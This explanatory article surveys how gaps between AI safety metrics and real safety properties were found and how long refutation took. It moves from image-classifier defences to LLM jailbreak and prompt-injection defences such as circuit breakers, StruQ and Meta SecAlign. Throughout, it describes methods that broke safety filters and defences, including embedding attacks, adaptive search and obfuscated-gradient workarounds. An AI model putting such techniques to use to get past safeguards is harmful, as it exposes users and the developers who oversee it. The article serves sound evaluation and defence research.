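# How gaps between AI safety metrics and safety properties were discovered, and how long discovery took

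## Safety metrics, safety properties and the dating of a discovery

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether caused by people's misuse or by the system's own behaviour. Much of the field's published work supports its claims with numbers. A company may report that its chatbot refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests, or a university group that a new training method cuts successful attacks almost to zero, and engineers, regulators and other researchers rely on these figures. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have repeatedly found that such a number had improved while the safety property it was meant to measure had not. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies and traces this problem through two literatures that usually develop separately, one on whether benchmarks (standard tests with a score) measure what their makers intend,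 and the other on whether training produces the behaviour that developers want.

A safety metric is a number reported as evidence that a system is safe. A safety property is the fact about the system that the number is meant to show. A gap exists when the metric looks good but the property does not hold, or holds far less than claimed.

In a hypothetical example, a team builds a filter that reads each message sent to a chatbot and blocks those that look like attempts to extract harmful instructions. The team tests it on 500 prompts that worked against earlier chatbots. The filter blocks 495, and the other five get through and draw harmful answers. The team announces that its filter stops 99 percent of attacks and makes the chatbot robust.

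The metric here is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden output, which is 1 percent. The property is being "robust", which most readers will take to mean that an attacker cannot get harmful output. The metric is evidence of the property only on the assumption that future attacks will resemble the 500 already tried.

The invented team's approach is common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. In 170, the designers tested only for kinds of risk they had defined in advance. The paper objects to presenting resistance to specific prompts as general safety, and recommends writing "observed frequency" instead of "probability".

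A gap can also arise without an attacker, when a score measures something other than the property it is named after. In psychometrics, the study of measuring mental traits, a score has construct validity if it tracks the attribute it is meant to measure, called its construct. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to HELM Safety, a public scoreboard for language models. Four of its datasets appear to test whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, almost every model passes almost every item, so the scores barely distinguish the models. On the fourth, HarmBench, a single tendency to refuse could not explain which of 81 models passed which of 398 items. A statistical model with three separate tendencies (for plain harmful requests, requests wrapped in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text) predicted unseen results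 clearly better than the best statistical model with only one.

Labels are also an unreliable guide when comparing benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how benchmarks with the same label rank the same models, and finds that agreement is often zero or negative for refusal, safety detection and bias. The paper acknowledges that well-made benchmarks could disagree in this way if the concept they measure has many aspects.

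### Why a fixed test cannot show that no attacker succeeds

Call the team's 500 prompts T, and call A the set of all prompts that an attacker could send. The metric is an average over T. The property concerns every member of A, including prompts that nobody has written yet:

metric = (prompts in T that succeed) / 500

property: no prompt in A succeeds

Even a perfect score on T leaves the rest of A unexamined, and the attacker chooses from all of A.

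Even if the 500 prompts were a random sample of everything attackers will ever send, five leaks would only place the true leak rate between about 0.3 and 2.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Attackers also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99 percent chance in 500. A real attacker would not need to rely on chance, because the team's results already include five prompts that work.

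Rare failures are even harder to catch by sampling. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of catching. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) states the general rule that a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε random inputs to have probability 1 − η of seeing at least one failure of a type that occurs on a fraction ε of test inputs. A 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 prompts, sixty times as many as the filter team ran.

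His more troubling case is a failure that is rare in testing but common in use, as can happen when engineers test a self-driving car mostly on dry roads and it is then sold to someone who lives with snow. He proves that if the expected number of inputs that trigger the failure in the whole test is below one sixth, any estimate of the risk in use will, in the worst case, be off by at least 5/24 of the risk that those inputs add. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof assumes a system that behaves exactly like a safe one on every other input. Ordinary systems may show signs of the problem on those other inputs.

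None of this is specific to AI. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes an asymmetry found throughout computer security. One observed failure shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because it may have flaws that nobody has found. Testing can therefore refute the claim that a safeguard is sufficient but never confirm it, so only a refutation can have a date.

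Mathematical proof is a partial solution. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes attacks, which give an upper bound on a system's robustness, from certificates, which are proofs about the system's behaviour and give a lower bound. But the paper's certificates hold only for the specified detector, type of change to the text and limits on the attacker.

Those limits are part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. The filter team could have claimed that an attacker who only sends text to the public chatbot, sees only its replies and makes at most 1,000 attempts will not obtain instructions for making explosives. That claim is worth testing because it could be wrong. It assumes black-box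 access, meaning the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's internal states and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

### Four routes to a discovery

An attack can disprove the claim. A static attack, like the 500 old prompts, stays the same whatever the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. If an adaptive attack works inside the threat model, the claim is false. If it fails, that is much weaker evidence that the claim holds, because the attacker may have made a mistake or given up early. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that people succeeded in settings where automated search had failed, and concluded that the most a test can do is fail to prove a defence broken. Srivastava adds a stricter limit.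 If a designer has hidden a trigger at random, so that a fraction ε of inputs set it off, then m black-box queries find it with a probability of at most m × ε, however the tester chooses them.

Held-out tests use data, question formats or models that played no part in building or tuning a method, so they can expose success that depends on familiar material. They are only as good as the separation between the training and test material. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) shows this on software data, where the same model ranked pairs of code lines correctly 83 percent of the time when the data were split by file, but 72 percent when it was trained on the past and tested on the future. Fine-tuning recovery extends the idea to abilities that a developer says are gone. The tester trains the model a little further and checks whether the ability returns. Because the model may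 have learned the ability afresh from the extra data, the tester also needs a comparison model that never had it. Recovery through further training does not refute a claim about attackers who can only type messages.

A downstream-task test measures whether a method helps with a practical job better than simpler methods do. It can expose scores that don't reflect practical usefulness. Gurov nearly published such a score. Of the forty code lines that his model rated most likely to change, 80 percent did change, against 15 percent of random lines. When he read the forty lines, he found that 37 were obvious cases, such as leftover debugging output, that no one needs a model to spot. With the obvious cases excluded, the model's top picks changed at 2.3 times the ordinary rate, compared with 1.7 times for a simple rule based on version history. A downstream-task test covers only one job at a time,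 and its result depends on how hard the tester worked on the simpler methods.

An outside audit is an examination by people who do not gain from the claim being true. It is defined by who does the testing, so it overlaps with the other routes, and an auditor can run an adaptive attack or a held-out test. Its advantage is that auditors have less motive to believe the claim. Carlini and colleagues observe that people who have spent great effort on a defence easily come to assume that it works. But auditors can examine only what they are allowed to see. Stewart and colleagues could analyse HarmBench item by item because HELM Safety publishes its item scores.

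### Dating a claim and its refutation

The claim date is the day the first public version of a claim appeared, usually as a preprint, a blog post or a company report. Conference acceptance comes months later, and using it would distort the measured delay. Suppose the filter team posts its paper on 1 March, another group publishes a working attack on 1 July, and a conference accepts the filter paper on 20 September. The delay is 122 days if counted from the first public version, but minus 81 days if counted from acceptance.

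The refutation date is the day a public test first contradicted the claim within its own threat model. This restriction comes from Carlini and colleagues, who hold that an attack outside the stated limits can be useful research without breaking the defence. If the filter paper promises protection against people typing messages, an attack by someone who holds the model's weights does not refute it. The rule favours authors who promise little. If a claim states no limits, the fairest reading is that it covers attackers with the same access as those in the paper's own experiments.

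Weaknesses that the authors disclosed themselves have a delay of zero. If the filter team lists its five leaking prompts, the zero delay applies only to those five, and a new way past the filter gets its own delay, counted from 1 March. The sentence "we did not test adaptive attacks" does not disclose a weakness, because it only identifies something the authors left untested. Even such statements are uncommon. Yu and colleagues found that 72 of their 210 benchmarks documented their blind spots.

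Histories of a failed claim tend to confuse three events: the first published warning that a type of evidence is weak, the decisive test that refutes the claim, and the point when the field stops using the metric as evidence. Only the date of the refutation is used to calculate the delay. These events can be years apart, and a warning can even come before the claim. For example, Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that evaluations without adaptive attacks are of very limited use, but in 2025 Nasr and colleagues found that most defences for language models were still tested with fixed prompt sets or generic attacks with small budgets.

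The end of reliance is the hardest moment to date, because it depends on what counts as an ending. Gurov illustrates this with 120 software projects, where the median life of a line of code is 1.3 years if it lasts until someone moves or edits it, and 3.0 years if it lasts until someone deletes it. Similarly, a benchmark may vanish from new papers, live on in a revised version, or stay in company reports long after researchers have dropped it. Reliance can also continue after formal withdrawal. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) tracks how long citations of retracted papers stay uncorrected there, and a significant portion were still uncorrected when its data collection stopped.

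### Why measured delays mislead

Safety claims that nobody has refuted have no refutation date. Statisticians call such cases censored, because observation stopped before the event occurred, if it ever will. Leaving them out makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose critics have refuted four of ten safety claims, after 3, 5, 8 and 12 months, and the other six still stand after at least a year. The average delay for the four refuted claims is 7 months, but this understates the typical delay for all ten. The data show that critics refuted 40 percent of the claims within a year. The median delay cannot be calculated yet, since fewer than half of the claims have been refuted. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how long exceptions persist in the rules that security software uses to detect attacks, has the same problem and reports the share of exceptions surviving at fixed ages instead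 of a median.

A list of refuted claims will make discovery appear to be speeding up even if its pace hasn't changed. A claim from this year is on the list only if it was refuted within months, while a claim from 2018 could have taken up to eight years.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored data, handles both problems by assuming that open cases would develop much as the closed ones did. This assumption is doubtful for safety claims, because some unrefuted claims have withstood serious attempts to break them, while others have never been challenged and gain no support from the passage of time. The Wikipedia study measures time from when a correction becomes possible, once the citation is on the page and the paper is officially retracted. The equivalent starting point for a safety claim would be when outsiders could first test the method, for instance when its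 code was released. There is still a good reason to count from the date of the claim, because people begin to rely on a claim when it appears.

Critics also choose which claims to test. They tend to attack famous ones sooner, which shortens the delays, while the same flaw in an obscure method may never be recorded. Nasr and colleagues deliberately chose twelve well-known defences and published on all of them at once. The twelve delays therefore end on the same day for the same reason and should not be treated as independent observations. Gurov had treated lines of code that developers delete together as independent, and correcting for this made his margins of error 2.4 to 19 times as wide. A collection of known gaps also cannot give the rate at which safety metrics fail, because it leaves out the claims that held up.

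The delay before a refutation also includes the time it takes someone to become interested, rebuild the method, run the test and write the paper. Carlini and colleagues mention one review of published defences in which the reviewers spent five times longer re-implementing the defences than testing them. A six-month delay may therefore include only a few weeks of searching for the flaw. Someone may also have found the flaw earlier and kept it secret, as an attacker who finds a way past a filter has good reason to do.

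## Defences for image classifiers, 2015 to 2024

The longest record of refuted safety claims concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "7" to a picture. Researchers broke the best-known defences between 2016 and 2020, and broke a much-discussed one from 2024 using techniques that were already several years old.

The defences were meant to stop adversarial examples, which are pictures that a network labels correctly until an attacker changes them slightly. Researchers measure the size of the change in three main ways: the number of changed pixels (L0), the straight-line distance between the two pictures (L2), or the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). A common limit for small colour photographs is an L∞ change of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 8 of 256 brightness levels, which a person can barely see. The safety metric is either the attack success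 rate or the robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures that the network still labels correctly under attack. The safety property is that no change within the limit makes the network mislabel a picture.

### Defensive distillation

The last step of a typical classifier, called the softmax, turns one raw score per label into a set of probabilities. If z_i is the score (or logit) for label i, its probability is

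F_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_l exp(z_l / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature pushes the probabilities closer together.

In November 2015 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence built on this formula in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave each training picture, which might be 60 percent "7" and 40 percent "1" for an untidy digit. They then trained a second network of the same design on those probabilities at the same temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 after training. They expected the softer labels to stop the second network from fitting its training pictures too closely, so that small changes to a picture would have little effect on the output.

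Papernot and colleagues tested each network by trying to get it to give 100 pictures each of the nine wrong labels, which makes 900 attempts per network. They used an existing attack that could change up to 112 pixels. At a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Ordinary accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The slopes the attack relied on shrank by factors of up to 10^30, which the researchers took as evidence that the network had become smoother.

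Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might do better, but wrote that an attacker who knew about the defence had no clear way to adapt to it, because the existing attacks were already close to optimal for any model. Their own paper gave reason to doubt this. Other researchers had found that a simpler change to the training labels made models partly resistant to a fast one-step attack, but when Papernot and colleagues tried their stronger attack on that defence, 86 percent of the attempts succeeded. They suggested that the simpler defence might stop only weak attacks, which turned out to be true of distillation as well.

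On 14 July 2016, Carlini and Wagner explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the defence had appeared to work. A network trained with its logits divided by a temperature of 100 compensates by making them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. The logits stay large when the temperature is set back to 1 after training. Suppose that the logits of two labels differ by 5 in the ordinary network. The losing label then has a probability of about 0.7 percent, and a small change to the picture changes it noticeably. In the distilled network the difference would be 500 and the probability about 10^-217, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The probability stays at zero after a small change to the picture, so the computed slope of the output is zero and attacks that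 rely on it fail.

The older attack, as first published, used the gradients of the logits instead. This avoids the rounding but gives all logits equal weight. A logit that moves from -100 to -90 has practically no effect on the output, whereas a fall from 10 to 0 in the leading logit can change the label. With logits in the hundreds, changes that barely affected the output outweighed those that could change the label.

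Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by T again while computing the slopes. This makes the slopes usable without changing the predicted label, because dividing every score by the same number preserves their order. After two smaller changes to how it chose pixels, the attack succeeded on 96.4 percent of attempts and altered 36.4 pixels on average, far fewer than the 112 allowed. The same attack succeeded 86 percent of the time on an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner cautioned that this comparison is not quite fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no evidence that distillation added robustness.

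Five days later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, from 88.03 percent to under 1.5 percent. This second static attack also depends on the slope at the output, so under Carlini and Wagner's explanation, its success rate would fall whether or not the network was robust.

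The July attack covered only MNIST and only one distance measure, the number of changed pixels. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) closed most of that gap with a new attack for each of the three distance measures. All three attacks succeeded on 100 percent of images against distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its slopes, by building high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and using them against the distilled one. In May 2017, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposed a repaired variant and accepted that attackers could evade the original. The original claim was then eighteen months old, and its refutation had been public for ten months.

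### Obfuscated gradients

Distillation was an early example of a wider problem with measuring defences by attack success rate. Most strong attacks on image classifiers compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that most increases the network's error. They take a small step in that direction, trim the result to stay within the limit, and repeat this hundreds of times. People want a defence to remove the wrongly labelled pictures near each original, but a defence can also lower the success rate by making the gradient useless. The attack then stalls and the metric improves just as much, although the wrongly labelled pictures are still there.

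Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named the second effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and described three forms of it. Gradients are shattered when the defence contains a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. They are stochastic when the defence makes random choices, so that each calculation gives a different gradient. They vanish or explode when the defence passes the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

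The researchers tested how common obfuscated gradients were among the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. They left out two defences that came with proofs and one that covered only black-box attackers. Of the remaining nine, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' attacks broke six of those completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly, with a success rate of 45 percent. The first version of the paper had counted eight defences and described all seven as broken. One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its designers had not put forward as a defence.

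Thermometer encoding is an example of shattered gradients. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because these digits change in discrete steps, ordinary gradient attacks cannot work through them. The encoding's designers built their own attack for it, trained the network against that attack, and reported 80 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30 percent by running the real encoding when computing the network's answer but substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The original evaluation already contained a warning sign, because adversarial images built on a different network had lowered accuracy to 67 percent. An attacker with full access to the defended network should do at least as well as one without it, so the 80 percent result meant that the designers' full-access attack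 was failing.

Similar substitutions defeated the other two forms. One defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its accuracy was 32.8 percent under its designers' strongest attack, and they dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend used a generative model to clean each picture before classification, and its designers claimed 46 percent accuracy under attack. They had ruled out attacking the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient with an approximation in place of the cleaning step, and accuracy fell to 9 percent.

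The refutation appeared on 1 February 2018, three days after ICLR announced its decisions. By then the claims had been public for at least three months, because ICLR had posted the submissions online when review began in late October 2017.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

After 2018 it became normal to test defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined from three leading conferences, although almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. Most of the thirteen added no robustness over an undefended baseline.

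This result is stronger evidence than a list of known failures would be, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the defences for the variety of their ideas before attacking them, and reported on all of them. The designers of all but one defence acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the remaining one never replied to the first message. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the underlying ideas was worthless, but they did not dismiss the ideas themselves.

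The original adaptive attacks were too weak, often because designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking what needed to change. Other designers had attacked only part of their system. For seven of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues say the remedy was to attack all or nearly all of the defence, including any steps that process the image before it reaches the network.

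A less obvious weakness lay in the loss function, the number that the attacker tries to raise, because a higher value does not always mean a more successful attack. Suppose that a defence combines a classifier with a detector of suspicious pictures, and the attacker adds up one score for fooling the classifier and another for slipping past the detector. The total can be very high for a picture that fools the classifier but sets off the detector every time, so even a perfect search for the highest total could return a failed attack. Tramèr and colleagues found unreliable loss functions in the evaluations of five defences. One of their solutions was to adjust the attacked picture until the network's internal response to it matched the response to a real picture of something else, which gives a detector little to detect.

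Another cause was that attacks searched too little or used the wrong method. Gradient attacks do badly on a network like k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, so that tiny changes to the picture cause large jumps in the output. Its designers chose this property to defeat gradient attacks, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown that such obstruction gives little protection. Attacks that only query the network's outputs sometimes worked better against defences with poor gradients.

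In every case the successful attack was simpler than the one in the original paper and used only known techniques. The designers had the tools they needed but no reason to keep going once their own attack had failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic procedure could replace fitting an attack to each defence.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In August 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan published a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes copies of each picture at several resolutions and adds random noise. It then takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracy of 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 labels, without training on adversarial examples.

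The claim looked more credible than most because the defence had withstood AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks. Its gradients also looked meaningful to people, as those of earlier robust networks had. Optimising a blank image towards "cat", for example, produced cat-like features.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, rebuilt the defence from its public code. Their version had 61.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The larger models behind the 72 percent figure were not public. On 100 test pictures, accuracy fell in stages. A plain gradient attack with 500 steps reduced it to 54.0 percent. Adversarial pictures built against a copy of the network that used a simple average instead of CrossMax reduced the real defence's accuracy to 32.6 percent. Averaging over the random noise lowered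 it to 27.5 percent, and more steps with a different loss function lowered it to 11.3 percent. The best combination of attacks left 10.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 percent on CIFAR-100.

An existing check would have exposed the weak evaluation earlier. It alters the network so that every test picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then measures how often the attack finds one. The original attack did so only 60 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues remarked that breaking a defence no longer seems to require new research ideas and is now mainly a matter of applying known techniques thoroughly.

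The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues also needed correction, because a bug let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the defence's stated limit. The original results therefore did not count as a refutation. Fort, one of the defence's two designers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues fixed it, added results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, and released a corrected version in February 2025, in which the defence still failed.

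### What held up

Adversarial training is the main survivor. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its average error on the training pictures small. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues published in 2017, adjusts them to make the error small on the worst version of each picture that an attack can find:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, θ) ]

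Here x is a training picture and δ is any change within the limit. At each training step, an iterative gradient attack searches for the worst δ, and the network then learns the correct label for the altered picture. The defence adds no component that blocks the gradient. Its robustness depends on the strength of the attack, however, which is why thermometer encoding, trained against a weak attack, was less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in several later defences that were combined with adversarial training.

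Athalye and colleagues could not substantially reduce the accuracy that Madry and colleagues had claimed for adversarially trained networks, which kept 47 percent on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. The only other ICLR defence of the nine to withstand the attacks was a variant of adversarial training. It had claimed only 16 percent accuracy at half that limit, where the version by Madry and colleagues exceeded 70 percent.

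At a robust accuracy of 47 percent, an attacker can still defeat the network on more than half of the pictures. Athalye and colleagues note that other researchers had found the method difficult to apply to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 labels, and that a network trained only against L∞ changes gains little protection against changes measured in other ways. The evidence for the defence is still that many capable people have tried and failed to break it.

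Zhang and colleagues name certificates and randomised smoothing as two other approaches that have lasted, both based on mathematics. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture, often about 1,000, and derives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Classifying so many copies makes it far slower than a single pass through a network.

### The delays

For the thirteen defences tested in 2020, conference years give only a rough range for the delay: one defence dates from 2018, seven from 2019 and five from 2020. The delay for the 2024 defence depends on which rebuttal is counted. Zhang and colleagues published their first after about three and a half months, but its attack exceeded the stated limit. A strict count therefore runs to their corrected version, or to the separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein if that was public sooner.

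| Claim | First public version | Refutation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | November 2015 | 14 July 2016 | 8 months |
| Seven ICLR 2018 defences | October 2017 or earlier | 1 February 2018 | 3 months or more (3 days after acceptance) |
| Thirteen defences tested by Tramèr and colleagues | 2018 to 2020, by conference year | February 2020 | from a few months to more than a year |
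| Ensemble everything everywhere | August 2024 | February 2025, corrected version | 6 months at most |
| Adversarial training | 2017 | none | still open after more than seven years |

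## Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, 2024 to 2026

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for the user. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can act through tools, because a hijacked agent can send emails, delete files or pass on private data.

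By 2020 nearly every designer of an image-classifier defence ran at least a weak adaptive attack on it. Nasr and colleagues judged in October 2025 that research on language models was in a worse state than image research had been a decade earlier. Part of the reason is that text is harder to attack automatically. Gradient attacks work well on images because pixel values change smoothly, but a prompt consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and swapping one token can change the answer unpredictably. The best-known gradient attack on language models, GCG, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise 20 tokens. Many researchers therefore tested defences on fixed sets of prompts instead.

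### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) presented a defence called circuit breakers. As a language model processes text, its layers turn the text into long lists of numbers called representations. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model forms certain representations as it produces a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, so a defender who disrupts those representations would not have to foresee every attack.

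Their method, representation rerouting, freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra weights on top of it. The training material consists of harmful answers, whose representations should change, and ordinary conversations, whose representations should stay as they were. If r(x) is the frozen model's representation of a text x, and r′(x) is the modified model's, training makes two numbers small:

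for harmful text: max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x)))

for ordinary text: ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the model's state on harmful text away from the state that used to produce the harmful answer, and the model should break off. The distance in the other formula penalises any change to the model's state on ordinary text. At step t of T, rerouting has weight α(1 − t/2T) and preservation has weight αt/2T, so training starts with almost all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weights. Llama 3 needed an extra step because it already refused harmful requests, so the training examples did not bring it into the harmful state. The researchers deleted the requests and kept only the harmful answers.

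The researchers tested the method with HarmBench's harmful requests and its standard set of attacks. The average success rate over ten conditions, one of them without any attack, fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral-7B. Scores for general ability hardly changed. In the paper's abstract, the researchers claimed protection "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". The training data contained none of the attacks, but the researchers had chosen the method's settings using fixed attack cases from HarmBench's validation set.

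One of the ten conditions gave the attacker far more power than a user has. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. An attacker who has the model's weights can skip the text and adjust those numbers directly, which allows inputs that no sentence could produce. Without a defence, this attack succeeded 92.1 percent of the time on Mistral and 80.4 percent on Llama. With circuit breakers, the rates were 15.7 and 9.6 percent.

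In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* argued that these low rates suggested a faulty attack. In other areas, an attacker with unlimited freedom to change a continuous input should always succeed, yet the reported rate was 9.6 percent. Implausible results for thermometer encoding had suggested the same problem with attacks on image classifiers. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack without any tuning, using the original code and scoring script. Two of them, a different optimisation rule and a more meaningful starting point, raised the rates to 57.2 percent on Mistral and 51.7 percent on Llama. The third, which collected 20 answers per request during the attack and counted it as a success if any was harmful, brought both models to 100 percent.

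The third change also loosened the definition of success, which is reasonable because an attacker needs only one usable answer. Schwinn and Geisler got 100 percent success with the same procedure on three models without circuit breakers. Their result therefore shows that the defence gave no measurable protection against this attacker, but not that it made anything worse.

How much that matters depends on the threat model. Schwinn and Geisler called the attacker unrealistically strong for proprietary models, whose weights outsiders cannot reach, and the original paper made much the same point in the caption of its results table. But both defended models had public weights, so anyone who downloaded them had this access. The original paper also presented its embedding result as a proxy for the worst case. The July test therefore refutes that part of the claim for attackers who have the weights,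 but gives little evidence about attackers who can only send prompts.

Evidence about typed attacks emerged over 15 months. In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler mentioned that other evaluators were already finding jailbreaks by hand. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, followed in August and studied people who try to jailbreak a model over several turns of conversation. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that an automated attacker using only text achieved a 100 percent success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench.

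The delay for this defence is therefore one to two months for an attacker with the weights, about two months for a patient person in conversation, and 16 months for an automated attacker that sends text. The last two matter to someone choosing a model for a public chatbot, and all three to someone releasing weights.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Circuit breakers were one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The twelve fall into four families.

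Three defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows the request. RPO uses an optimiser to find a prompt that protects against known jailbreaks.

Another three defences change the model by training: circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. StruQ and Meta SecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions that arrive inside data. Nasr and colleagues describe all three as training on examples of attacks, which fits StruQ and Meta SecAlign better than circuit breakers, which were trained on harmful answers.

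Four are filters, meaning separate programs that label incoming text as safe or unsafe: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

The remaining two defences depend on something the attacker does not know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model does not return the key. MELON runs the agent twice, once on the user's task and once on a harmless summarising task. If the agent tries the same actions both times, the instructions must have come from the material it was reading.

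Nasr and colleagues chose for each defence the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. There were four types:

| Attacker | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | the model's weights | the published GCG method, used only on RPO |
| Reinforcement learning: a language model that learns from its failures | text in; answers and word probabilities out | 32 sessions of five attempts for each target |
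| Evolutionary search: a language model that rewrites the most promising attempts | text in; answers out, plus the filter's own score where there was one | up to 800 queries for each scenario |
| People | a web page showing what the agent did | over 500 participants, 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes |

"The Attacker Moves Second" tested two jailbreak defences, RPO and circuit breakers, on HarmBench. It tested eight of the ten prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent handles messages, travel bookings and files. It tested the other two, StruQ and Data Sentinel, on tasks in which the model had no tools.

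Most of the twelve original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Meta SecAlign had reported a 2 percent success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and evolutionary search reached 96 percent. StruQ failed in every case tested. RPO let through 98 percent of the reinforcement-learning attacks and 96 percent of the gradient attacks. Attackers could still switch a model protected by Data Sentinel to a different task, which the model then performed with over 80 percent accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

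Some of the fixed-attack scores had little to do with the defence. Nasr and colleagues measured an attack success rate as low as 1 percent for Spotlighting, but only on a model already hardened by Meta SecAlign's training. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28 percent of the time with Spotlighting and 30 percent without it, while evolutionary search succeeded 99 percent of the time with it and 100 percent without it. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack had a 0 percent success rate with no defence at all, so that test could not have shown any defence to be useful there. Evolutionary search succeeded 75 percent of the time against the same undefended model.

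GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the headline figure. With defences added, the search succeeded against it between 47 and 81 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise this rate, but they did not test this.

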